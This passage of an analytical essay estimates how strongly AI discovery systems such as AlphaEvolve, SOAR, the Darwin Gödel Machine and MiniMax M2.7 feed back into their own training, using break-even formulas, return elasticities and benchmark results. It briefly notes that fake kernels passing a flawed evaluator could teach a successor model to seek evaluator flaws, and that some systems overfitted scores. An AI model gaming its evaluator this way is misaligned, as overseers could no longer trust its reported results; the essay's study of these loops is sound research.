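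N × h = p × R × s × H

This leaves out the cost of running Gemini to write the candidates and the time people spend setting up the evaluator.

A large search might test 5,000 candidates at 100 hours each, the evaluation time that Novikov and colleagues consider feasible, for a total of 500,000 hours. The training run in the earlier example, with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, would take about 4.2 million chip-hours if each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so cutting its training time by 1% would save about 42,000 chip-hours. Even if the search were certain to succeed, its result would have to be used in 12 such runs, or one run 12 times as large, to save as much computing time as the search used.

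But timing a tiling heuristic should take far less than 100 hours. Google's search finished in days, and fitting 500,000 hours of evaluation into five days would have required more than 4,000 chips running around the clock. If each test took six minutes on one chip, the whole search would use 500 chip-hours, and the faster kernel would save more than 80 times that in a single training run. Even if only one search in twenty succeeded, searches would on average save four times the chip-hours they used.

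According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a developer of that size put 25% of the money into training, a 1% saving on training would be worth about $25 million per quarter. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, even the expensive search would cost only $1 million.

So a search can be very profitable and still hardly improve the next model. Google would have good reason to run it for the money alone. But if its engineers would have found an equally good heuristic six months later, R should count only the training runs in those six months.

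### Why a better recipe can be worth much more

A training recipe covers the model's design, the choice of data and the rule for adjusting the parameters. Changing the recipe can reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability across the whole run, not just in the 5% that one kernel takes up. A recipe that halves total training time doubles the effective compute in a run of the same length, as would 69 successive 1% savings in training time. Efficiency doubles in 141 days if it improves sixfold a year, and in 110 days if it improves tenfold.

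Faster kernels can't easily match this. If every operation in training ran 23% faster, the total time would fall by only 19%. To halve it, engineers would have to double the speed of every operation, or more than double the speed of the operations that take up most of that time.

Novikov and colleagues give an example of a larger gain in their 2026 update. AlphaEvolve doubled the training speed of Klarna's transformer, and the model's quality also improved. Better tiling could not have improved quality in a run of the same length. Either AlphaEvolve changed something that affects what the model learns, or Klarna used some of the saved time for more training.

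Recipes are harder to evaluate than kernels, though. A new recipe changes the mathematics, so researchers can't just time it. They have to train a model and check how good it is, which can make h in the break-even formula very large. They can save money by testing on small models, but the results may not carry over to large ones. Davidson gives a made-up example in which a change in model design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A search that used only small models might discard that change in favour of one that made training 1.2 times as efficient at every scale. Engineers can time a kernel on the exact matrix shapes that the large model will use and be fairly confident of the saving before the training run begins.

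## How a better model feeds back into discovery

If a faster kernel makes Gemini slightly better, that gain feeds back into discovery only if the better Gemini helps AlphaEvolve find more. The return elasticity, e, is the percentage rise in a discovery system's output when its base model's effective compute rises by 1%. Suppose a system makes 1,000 useful discoveries a year. After a 1% rise in effective compute, it would make 1,010 if e is 1, 1,002 if e is 0.2, and still 1,000 if e is zero.

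### Whether stronger models find more

AlphaEvolve normally uses both a small and a large Gemini model. Novikov and colleagues also tested it with only a small model on tensor decomposition, the mathematical problem behind the 48-multiplication method. They averaged the results over several matrix sizes and three random seeds. With the same computing budget, the small model alone did worse than the full system. They call the difference significant but show it only as a curve and give no number from which e could be calculated.

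The test also changed two things at once, because the pair includes a stronger model and produces a wider variety of suggestions. Novikov and colleagues give this variety as one reason for using the pair. Running the large model alone would have helped to separate the two effects. The gap between a small Gemini and a large one is also far bigger than any improvement a 1% saving could produce.

FunSearch did not benefit from larger models, so its return elasticity e is near zero. This is probably because it evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and its prompts contained only earlier solutions. A model that knew more about the problem had little chance to use that knowledge. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, and its prompts give the model much more information. The return elasticity therefore depends on the search program as well as the model, and Google could raise it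 by improving AlphaEvolve's code without changing Gemini.

In newer experiments, researchers kept the tasks and the harness fixed and changed only the model. In ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026), agents worked for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in areas like software engineering, optimisation and machine learning. They could submit their work to a hidden judge, read the feedback and try again, much as AlphaEvolve does with its evaluator. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 36.8 out of 100 after two hours, slightly more than its predecessor GPT-5.4 scored after six.

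The average score S after t hours closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β describes how sharply the score rises. A better model can lower t_mid, so that it finds the same things sooner, or raise S_max, so that it finds things a weaker model would probably miss even in a long run. For AlphaEvolve, raising S_max matters more. Its search for the tiling heuristic took only days, so there was little time left to save.

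The ByteDance researchers also measured how much agents gained in two hours on 18 tasks where all the models started from similar scores. This gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Among the leading models from all companies, it doubled roughly every three months, though this trend is less reliable because other companies' models ran in a different harness. The newer models gained more mainly because a larger share of their submissions beat their previous best.

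Evolutionary searches waste many edits that a better model could avoid. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, with five different base models. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common edits just tuned numbers, while edits that restructured a program or made it more efficient were more likely to raise its score. Each run lasted 100 iterations, but the best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most iterations did not contribute to it.

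Higher scores didn't always mean better programs, though. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored solutions to competitive programming problems on private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. Measuring e therefore requires tests that the search hasn't used, like the half of the matrix shapes that Google held out to test the tiling heuristic.

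### TasteVal and the skill of choosing experiments

Discovery in AI research often depends on deciding which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models do this when they don't have to write the code. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher can't score better by being a better programmer.

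The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that no model can train on them. They published one task that they left out of the benchmark. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same Coder and limits. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

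Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

for the same score. If an expert used all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2.

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Until December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

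Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores that models and experts reached with the whole budget. By this measure, the leading models' performance has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two results are compatible because progress on a task slows down over time. If the last 20 hours of an expert's attempt add only a few percent to the score, a model that is a few percent better can pass the expert's final score in half the time. The three-month doubling is therefore a good guide to how quickly a system finds a known amount of improvement, but a poor one to how much more it finds in a search of fixed length.

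We can use both trends to get a rough idea of e. By the figures of Ho and colleagues, the effective compute of leading models has been growing about 26-fold a year, counting larger training runs as well as better efficiency. A doubling every three months is 16-fold a year, which gives

e = ln 16 / ln 26 ≈ 0.85

The final scores grew only about 1.8-fold a year, which gives an e of about 0.2. An e of 0.85 is probably too high, because Jaffe and Sherburn's data imply that the general capability of leading models rose about a third faster after December 2025 than before. Correcting for this lowers e to about 0.6. These values all depend on the assumption that designing experiments on one GPU resembles what AlphaEvolve does, which is only partly true.

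The tasks are also easier than real AI research because they come with a quick and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, but a better model plausibly helps less when nobody can measure success directly. A search for better training recipes would often have this problem, though AlphaEvolve's kernel searches don't.

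Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to classify 540 final submissions from the models by where their methods came from. Some were standard recipes with tuned settings, most of the better ones combined known components, and a few changed a component. None contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts, working under the same limits, didn't invent anything either. For a kernel this may not matter much, since combining known tricks cleverly can save as much time as inventing a new one.

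### Why the feedback takes months

AlphaEvolve found its tiling heuristic in days, but Novikov and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop takes months. Most of that time goes into training and testing the next model. A heuristic introduced halfway through a training run speeds up only the second half, so its full benefit comes only in the next run.

If the whole cycle takes six months, cutting the search from four days to two would shorten it by only about 1%. In the same six months, independent progress that improved efficiency sixfold a year would make training about 2.4 times as efficient. AlphaEvolve would get a much better Gemini at the end of the cycle, but its own work would have made training only 1% more efficient.

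In 2025, Novikov and colleagues also proposed improving the base model without relying on compute savings. A long search gets better results out of Gemini than Gemini can produce by itself. Google could distil these results into the next Gemini by training it to produce directly what its predecessor reached only after thousands of attempts. For example, engineers could collect the edits that raised a program's score, along with the prompts that led to them, and train the next model to respond to similar prompts with similar edits. They described this as a natural next step that would probably also improve the next AlphaEvolve. SOAR, another discovery system, already trains its model on the results of its own searches.

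Distillation could strengthen the loop far more than a faster kernel does, because it improves the model at the work the discovery system needs. The system benefits only once the new model is trained, though training an existing model further can be much quicker than pretraining one from scratch. Distillation also makes a flawed evaluator more dangerous, because if fake kernels get into the training examples, the next model may learn to look for flaws in the evaluator.

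### What many passes add up to

A simple model shows how the gains might develop if the loop runs again and again. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers do not come from Google. Each pass consists of a search, a training run that uses the result, and the new model's return to the discovery system. If s(n) is the gain in effective compute from pass n, the next gain is

s(n+1) = d × s(n) × exp(e × s(n))

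The factor d is the share of the opportunity that remains after each pass, since the system finds the easiest savings first. The exponential is the feedback: a gain of s(n) in the base model's effective compute raises the discovery system's output by a factor of exp(e × s(n)). Earlier gains stay in the model, so their effects accumulate. (Strictly speaking, s is the natural logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows, but for small gains this is almost the same as the percentage.)

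If the first gain is 1% (s = 0.01) and d is 0.8, then without feedback the second gain is 0.8%, the third is 0.64%, and all the gains together come to 5%. That total is about the most that improving Gemini's one matrix kernel could ever save, so 0.8 is a reasonable value of d for a system that keeps working on the same kernel. Feedback with e = 1 raises the second gain to 0.808% and the total to 5.1%.

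| Return elasticity e | Second gain | All gains together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0.80% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.81% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.88% | 6.6% |
| 22.3 | 1.00% | No limit |

With e = 1, the feedback adds just over 0.1 percentage points. If a 1% saving is equivalent to about two days of ordinary efficiency progress, the feedback from all passes combined is equivalent to less than six hours. Most of the 5% would come from running the search repeatedly, and Google could get that part even if the base model never improved.

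For the second gain to be as large as the first, the feedback has to make up for the lost opportunity, so d × exp(e × s) has to equal 1. This gives

e = ln(1/d) / s

which is about 22 with these numbers. A 1% improvement in Gemini would have to make AlphaEvolve about 25% more productive. The rough estimates from TasteVal are all below 1.

The result depends heavily on s and d. With a first gain of 10% and the same d, an e of 2.2 would be enough. If each pass used up only 1% of the opportunity, an e of 1 would be enough even with gains of 1%. A system that moved from kernel to kernel, or from kernels to training recipes, could have a much higher d than one that kept optimizing the same code. Distillation could also make the system more productive without first raising effective compute. Distillation would have to raise productivity by 25% in each pass to keep the gains steady, which seems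 much easier to achieve than an e of 22.

The model leaves out progress from other research, which could easily hide a weak loop. If that progress makes the base model 2.4 times as efficient between passes, an e of only 0.25 makes the discovery system about 25% more productive. Its gains could then stay at 1% per pass for years, and the loop would appear to sustain itself even though nearly all of the increase in productivity came from other research.

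### From one kernel to AI research as a whole

The prospects are better if AI can improve every part of its own development. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider AI systems that could do all the work of AI research, from choosing the questions to training the models. Better software would let a company run more such systems, or more capable ones, on the same chips. These systems would improve the software further, and progress could keep accelerating without any new hardware. As in the repeated-pass model, the easy improvements go first, which works against this acceleration.

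Which force wins depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the repeated-pass model, the corresponding number is

r = e × s / ln(1/d)

which compares the boost from each pass with the loss of opportunity. With s = 0.01, d = 0.8 and e = 1, it is only 0.045. Eth and Davidson get a much more favourable answer for AI software as a whole. They compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers, and find that efficiency has probably grown faster, which puts r above 1.

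Their conclusion is sensitive to the data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of yearly growth in efficiency, ranging from 1.5-fold for small-scale pretraining to tenfold for the whole training process. If research effort tripled each year, these would give an r of 0.4 and 2.1, below and above the threshold of 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also finds a good deal of evidence for an r above 1, but warns that the estimates rest on weak data and on models that may have the wrong form. Even a high r would eventually fall, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, because returns get worse as software approaches the limits of its efficiency.

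Cunningham and colleagues show why a feedback loop through kernels is weaker than one through all of research. They calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it. When AI improves only one part of training, one of these elasticities is that part's share of the total cost, which is only about 5% for Gemini's kernel. Kernels also have limited room to improve. One that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed, while better training methods have raised efficiency by orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts it is good at and progress then slows until it can improve the others.

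They estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself across AI research as a whole. For that, a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of how capable models are, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the arrival of coding agents, the gain has been about 9%. They stress that this is a rough estimate and that the gain has been rising.

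The 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so it may miss the value of better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, on the trend since December 2025, each point on the index also makes experimental compute about 15% more effective, compared with only about 4% on the earlier trend. If AI ran all the experiments and no research money went to people, the higher figure could be enough to make the loop self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, it would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took up more than about 30% of spending.

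Jaffe and Sherburn present these calculations as naive extrapolations. The calculations assume that AI's ability to pick worthwhile problems improves as quickly as its ability to design experiments, which is doubtful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. People still choose AlphaEvolve's problems, so this weakness does not stop the feedback loop, but it limits how much of the research a better Gemini can take over.

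### Whether research would run out of chips

The strongest objection to a software-only loop is that experiments need compute. A thousand AI researchers may have a thousand times as many ideas as one, but if they share the same chips, most of those ideas will have to wait to be tested. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If experiments are already the bottleneck, more or better AI researchers will add little.

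Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have also reduced the computing time each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. They respond similarly to the objection that training each new model takes months: as training becomes more efficient, developers can shorten it. A faster kernel shortens both experiments and training, though only by about 1%. But developers have often used the computing time saved to train larger models instead, and the experiments that matter may then grow along with the models.

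TasteVal also argues that better researchers need fewer experiments. Opus 5.5 matched the experts with less than half their GPU time. More thinking may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it began predicting their results and deciding beforehand when to abandon one. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 for 53% more money, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement.

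These results come from tasks that fit on one GPU. It is much less certain whether good judgement can replace compute in experiments that need thousands of GPUs, because the benefits of some methods only appear at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues know of one attempt to estimate, from changes in relative prices, how far researchers and experimental compute can replace each other, and it was inconclusive.

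A chip shortage hinders the search for a better training recipe more than the search for a faster kernel. Timing a kernel's tiling heuristic takes so little compute that AlphaEvolve could test thousands of candidates even if Google had no chips to spare for other research, but speeding up that kernel can save only about 5% of training time. A better training recipe could save half or more, but finding one would take chips that other experiments also need.

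## Other systems and how much of the loop each one closes

Several research groups have searched for better training recipes on models small enough to train in minutes or hours. Yang's Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), describes a system in which language models propose changes to a recipe and an automated executor turns the proposals into experiments. The system found a pretraining recipe that halved training time and a post-training recipe that raised accuracy from 48% to 69%.

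These gains would probably be smaller for a model like Gemini, because a simple research recipe is much easier to improve than one a large company has been refining for years. The language models that proposed the ideas stayed fixed during the search, and the new recipes were used to train test models, not their own successors.

Another chapter of the dissertation comes closer to a loop, because a model's own output goes back into its training. The model generates more text from a fixed amount of human text, and training on the generated text improves its pretraining. However, the chapter does not use a discovery system to search for better methods.

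### A search across model design, data and learning rules

In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) used one system on three parts of AI development. In each round, a language model writes a new program using notes on published research and earlier attempts. An evaluator trains a model with the program and scores the result, and an analysis step condenses the logs into a report for later rounds.

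The first task was to design a form of attention that needs less computation. In a standard transformer, the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, while in linear attention it grows in proportion to the length. The system wrote 1,350 candidate designs in 1,773 rounds, and 105 of them beat DeltaNet, a human-designed linear attention model. Xu and colleagues then trained five of the 105 at a larger size and tested them on 16 benchmarks. The best averaged 52.0%, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, another human design.

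For the second task, the system wrote rules for cleaning pretraining text. Models with 3 billion parameters averaged 44.1% on 18 benchmarks after training on the cleaned text, compared with 40.2% after training on the original and 42.4% after training on the best existing dataset in the comparison. In the third task, reinforcement learning, the best new algorithm raised the score on one mathematics test from 67.5% to 80%.

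Xu and colleagues attributed 52% of all the attention designs to the notes on earlier papers and 38% to the system's own experiments, and classed the other 10% as novel. Among the 105 successful designs, only 7% were novel. This suggests that the system mostly recombined ideas that human researchers would also have had, though the designs are no less useful for that.

Xu and colleagues describe the three results together as a closed loop for AI self-improvement. The results show the discovery link of that loop, which is improving the ingredients of a language model. But the models that benefited were test models, and a linear attention model with 1.3 billion parameters can't take over designing its successors.

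There is also weak evidence that a better base model might not help this system much. When packing circles into a square, it reached similar scores with GPT-5-mini and with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Several other systems have reached almost the same score on that problem, so a stronger model had little room to do better.

### Designing algorithms or tuning numbers

Some of these gains may not require a language model. Ordinary statistical programs have for years tuned hyperparameters, the settings in a training recipe such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment to the parameters. If such a program finds an equally good recipe, the language model has added nothing, and a better one may add nothing either.

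Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* using autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's public project in which an agent edits the training code of a language model with about 50 million parameters. Each trial trained the model for five minutes on one GPU, and each method had three runs with 24 hours of training time per run. The agent could rewrite the code freely, while the classical programs could change only 14 hyperparameters. The table gives the best loss from each run, averaged over the three runs, in bits per byte of text (lower is better).

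| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.991 |
| Agent editing code, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES (classical) | 0.9785 |
| Agent editing code, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE (classical) | 0.9768 |
| Centaur, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agents fall short of TPE, the best classical program. With Claude Opus 4.6, the difference is only 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between runs, so the agent essentially tied with TPE. Still, the agent could rewrite everything and did no better than TPE, which adjusted only 14 numbers.

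The best method, Centaur, combined the two approaches. CMA-ES proposed every trial, but in 30% of trials a language model was given its statistics and could replace the proposal, which it nearly always did. The combination helps because the language model supplies knowledge of transformers that CMA-ES lacks, while CMA-ES keeps track of earlier results, which the language models in the main experiments had trouble doing. Some of these models chose settings that didn't fit in the GPU's memory about as often as random guessing did, even though their prompts listed every earlier failure.

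These scores don't show what kind of edits an agent made. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the comparison as evidence that the agent's edits behaved like hyperparameter search, and introduces a benchmark that examines the edits themselves. The benchmark contains ten research projects. Eight have their own training algorithms, and the other two have methods for combining or shrinking finished models. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve a project's code. The benchmark then runs the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the resulting model on a test the agent could not access.

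Chi and colleagues convert all results to one scale, on which 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1.0 is a perfect result. The average score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, a sixth of the way from the original algorithm to a perfect result. More than two fifths of all attempts made the algorithm worse or produced no usable model. There is no human score for comparison, and a perfect result may be impossible for models this small, so the scores don't show whether experts would have done better.

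A separate language model classified the edits. Of 263 submissions, 141 changed only how training was run, for example its length, its hyperparameters or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 also changed how the model learns, through the loss it minimises, the rule for updating its parameters, the signal it learns from or the data. Those 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141.

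Part of that gap comes from a single task, a puzzle game that a small language model learned to play by reinforcement learning. Some agents replaced the reinforcement learning with training on examples of optimal moves, and their models then solved every puzzle. This makes sense when a program can compute the optimal moves, but nobody has such a program for most of what language models need to learn. Without this task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. Stronger systems also change the learning method more often, so some of the remaining gap may reflect their general ability.

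Two of the tasks resemble the later stages of training a language model, and the agents achieved very little on them. In one, a model learned to program from examples, and the best of 29 configurations raised the share of problems it solved from 12.7% to 13.8%. In the other, a small model learned from a larger one, and the best configuration raised its score on competition mathematics from 43.6% to 44.9%.

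Chi and colleagues argue that recursive self-improvement will depend mostly on better learning algorithms, because every later training run inherits them. Later runs can also inherit faster kernels, but kernels have less room to improve, as Cunningham and colleagues also point out. The benchmark results suggest that today's agents can change learning algorithms but don't yet gain much from doing so.

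The agents did better with more reasoning effort. Between the lowest and highest settings, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Part of the increase in score came from having fewer failures, since most attempts that produced no usable model were at the two lowest settings.

### From small models to large training runs

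A recipe found on a small model helps close the loop only if it also works on a model large enough to run the discovery system. Xu and colleagues tested this in stages, screening attention designs on models with about 20 million parameters, repeating the test at 340 million, and then training the five chosen designs at 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

Screening 1,350 designs makes it easy to pick some that were merely lucky. In the first stage, each design answered 500 questions from each of ten benchmarks. If a model gets about half of them right, chance typically shifts its average by 0.7 percentage points. If all the designs had been as good as DeltaNet, about 30 would still have appeared to beat it by 1.4 points or more. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by also using the training loss and testing again at larger sizes.

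At the largest size, four of the five designs kept a visible advantage over DeltaNet (0.97, 0.75, 0.57 and 0.44 points), and the fifth roughly matched it (0.07 points ahead). Because the 0.97 is the best of five results, another training run of the same design might well score lower. The drop-off was larger among the reinforcement learning algorithms. Ten beat the standard algorithm on a model with 4 billion parameters, but only three showed statistically significant improvements in every area tested at 14 billion.

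This evidence is encouraging, but the tests were much smaller than the training run of a leading model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the attention tests used from about 10¹⁷ to 8 × 10²⁰ operations per model, a roughly 6,500-fold range. The earlier example of a large run, with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, is another 7,700 times larger. The text-cleaning rules were tested closest to that scale, on models that used about 9 × 10²¹ operations each. Better data may also carry over to larger models more easily than a new design, since formatting errors and duplicates interfere with training at any size. However, a large model may learn more from the text that the rules remove.

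Hyperparameters are the least likely to carry over to larger runs. A five-minute limit favours models that learn quickly at first, and the best number of layers for such a run is a poor guide to the best number for a run that lasts months. A developer can still use the same search method at each size, but then has to pay for the larger trials. Small tests can also screen out changes that help only at large scale, as in Davidson's example.

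Even a design that keeps its advantage may take longer to train. ASI-Evolve compares designs after training them on the same number of tokens and doesn't write optimised kernels for them. Xu and colleagues warn that their designs may therefore run more slowly than the best human-engineered ones. If a new design takes longer to process each token, a developer can't train it on as many tokens in the same time, and a one-point advantage could disappear. A system like AlphaEvolve could help by writing faster kernels for the new design.

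### Search results that retrain the searcher

SOAR closes all four links, but only for one kind of puzzle. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) gave it puzzles from the ARC benchmark, each of which shows a few pairs of coloured grids. SOAR has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle, a language model writes 3,000 programs and makes 3,000 attempts to repair them. SOAR then trains the model on the results and starts the next round with the improved model.

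Most programs fail, so training only on the successes would waste much of the search. SOAR also trains on failed programs, relabelling them as correct solutions to new puzzles whose answers are whatever the programs produce. With one 14-billion-parameter model, training on successes alone raised the share of practice puzzles solved by sampling from 29% to 35%, and adding relabelled failures raised it to 36%.

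Pourcel and colleagues ran four rounds on 400 practice puzzles, which raised the share that each of the five models solved by 19 to 27 percentage points. They also tested the models on 400 other puzzles, and the table shows the share of these that each model solved at different stages. The last stage is two more rounds of training on attempts at the test puzzles themselves, without their solutions.

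| Model | Search only | Trained on its own results | Trained on all models' results | After two rounds on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 14.3% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 19.9% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.3% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 25.6% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| Mistral, 123 billion | 26.3% | 28.5% | 40.1% | 45.5% |

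The second column of results best measures each model's own loop, and it shows gains of only 2 to 9 points. Much of the remaining improvement came from pooling the results of all five models and all rounds. For the smallest model, the pool included solutions from models up to 17 times its size, so part of its improvement came from stronger models, which a developer with only one leading model would not have.

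Running the same experiment with an untrained model is still useful because it shows what the system would have achieved through search alone, without feedback. It also tests whether the computing power used for training would have been better used on a longer search. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle, and the trained one was well ahead even when both used the same amount of computing.

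The gains per round shrank, and Pourcel and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the solutions lacked variety. SOAR also doesn't make training faster. Its results become training examples for the next model, as in the distillation that Novikov and colleagues proposed for AlphaEvolve. Pourcel and colleagues suggest adding SOAR's method to AlphaEvolve, but they tested it only on ARC, and writing better programs for ARC's coloured grids doesn't imply that the method would produce better kernels or training recipes.

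### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can also improve by modifying its own code, as in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify its code, and the modified agents went on to modify themselves. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The changes included more precise editing tools and a way to make several attempts and choose the best.

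Zhang and colleagues tested whether the feedback mattered by repeating the experiment with the original agent making all the modifications. That version improved at first but soon levelled off. So the improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents, which is the kind of return the fourth link requires.

However, the experiment did not train a model, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work because of the computing it would require. Their improvements still work when the model changes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. A developer could therefore reuse an improved harness with each new model, and its gains would add to those from better training.

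A newer experiment suggests that these gains are smaller when the starting point is better. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 each edited the harness that ran them. The edited harnesses scored about 5 points above the original on tasks the models hadn't used while editing, and were about as good as the harnesses the models use in commercial products. The benchmarks differ from those in the earlier experiment, so the 5 points and the earlier 30 aren't directly comparable. If self-editing mostly recovers what a good engineering team would have built, it saves labour but doesn't make the system much better than engineers could.

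### Models at work on their developers' training software

Companies have more reason than academic groups to deploy what their systems find. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a Meta system in which language models write kernels for NVIDIA and AMD chips and for Meta's own AI chips. The system solved all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks, and made some operations in Meta's products up to 17 times as fast as their PyTorch versions. It also cut kernel development time from weeks to hours.

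Meta uses these kernels to train and run the models that choose which advertisements people see. This completes discovery and deployment, but an advertising model can't write kernels, so training it faster doesn't improve KernelEvolve. This resembles AlphaEvolve's work for Klarna, except that Meta also develops language models. If Meta used KernelEvolve on their training code and then used the resulting models to power KernelEvolve, the loop could close.

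By writing kernels automatically, KernelEvolve can also let a company use new chips sooner, a benefit that speedup figures don't measure. If a chip lacks a kernel for even one of a model's operations, Meta may have to run that operation on separate machines, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay, or postpone using the chip. For a developer short of computing power, using new chips sooner might be worth more than a slightly faster kernel on the old ones.

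In *Sol-H3*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to a system at NVIDIA that speeds up MiniMax-H3, a video generator with 33 billion parameters. The system searches for faster ways to run the model under what they call a fixed contract. It may combine kernels, rearrange data in memory or use less precise numbers, but it may not change the generation task, for example by using fewer steps to turn noise into a video. Without this rule, an agent could skip most of the steps and attribute the time saved to faster code.

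The headline speedup of about 30 times comes largely from changes that people made outside the contract, where they reduced the number of steps and generated a low-resolution draft first. In another test on eight GPUs or fewer, Sol-H3 was 13 to 17 times as fast as the original and used 4 steps instead of 49. The reduction in steps alone could account for a factor of up to 12, leaving at least 1.04 to 1.4 for everything else. In a stricter comparison, one improvement shortened the total time by 2.6% without changing the output on the tested inputs.

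Li and colleagues conclude that their search is good at well-defined engineering problems with checkable answers, but that people still have to design the overall method. Sol-H3 makes a finished video-generation model run faster, so it closes none of the loop's links after discovery.

The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a more direct connection between its language model M2.7 and model training. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), M2.7 monitors training runs, reads the logs, finds the causes of problems, fixes code and adjusts settings, while researchers plan the experiments and decide what to do next. An internal version of M2.7 wrote the whole harness for this work. According to MiniMax's model card, the model also built dozens of skills for reinforcement learning experiments during its own development.

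MiniMax estimates that M2.7 handles 30% to 50% of the daily work of improving its models. If M2.7 did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go 1.4 to 2 times as fast, or less if experiments had to wait for chips. M2.7 might also do some tasks more thoroughly than people would have had time for.

M2.7 also ran 100 rounds of changes and tests on an internal programming harness without human help, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Of the systems other than AlphaEvolve, M2.7 comes closest to closing the loop in developing a general-purpose language model, because it works on training its own model family. But most of what MiniMax describes is debugging and routine engineering, and it reports no comparison with a model trained without this help.

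### The systems compared

The table shows how far through the loop each system's results get. For the third and fourth links, only a successor to the system's own base model counts.

| System | Discovery | Deployment in training | Better or earlier successor | Return to the discovery system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
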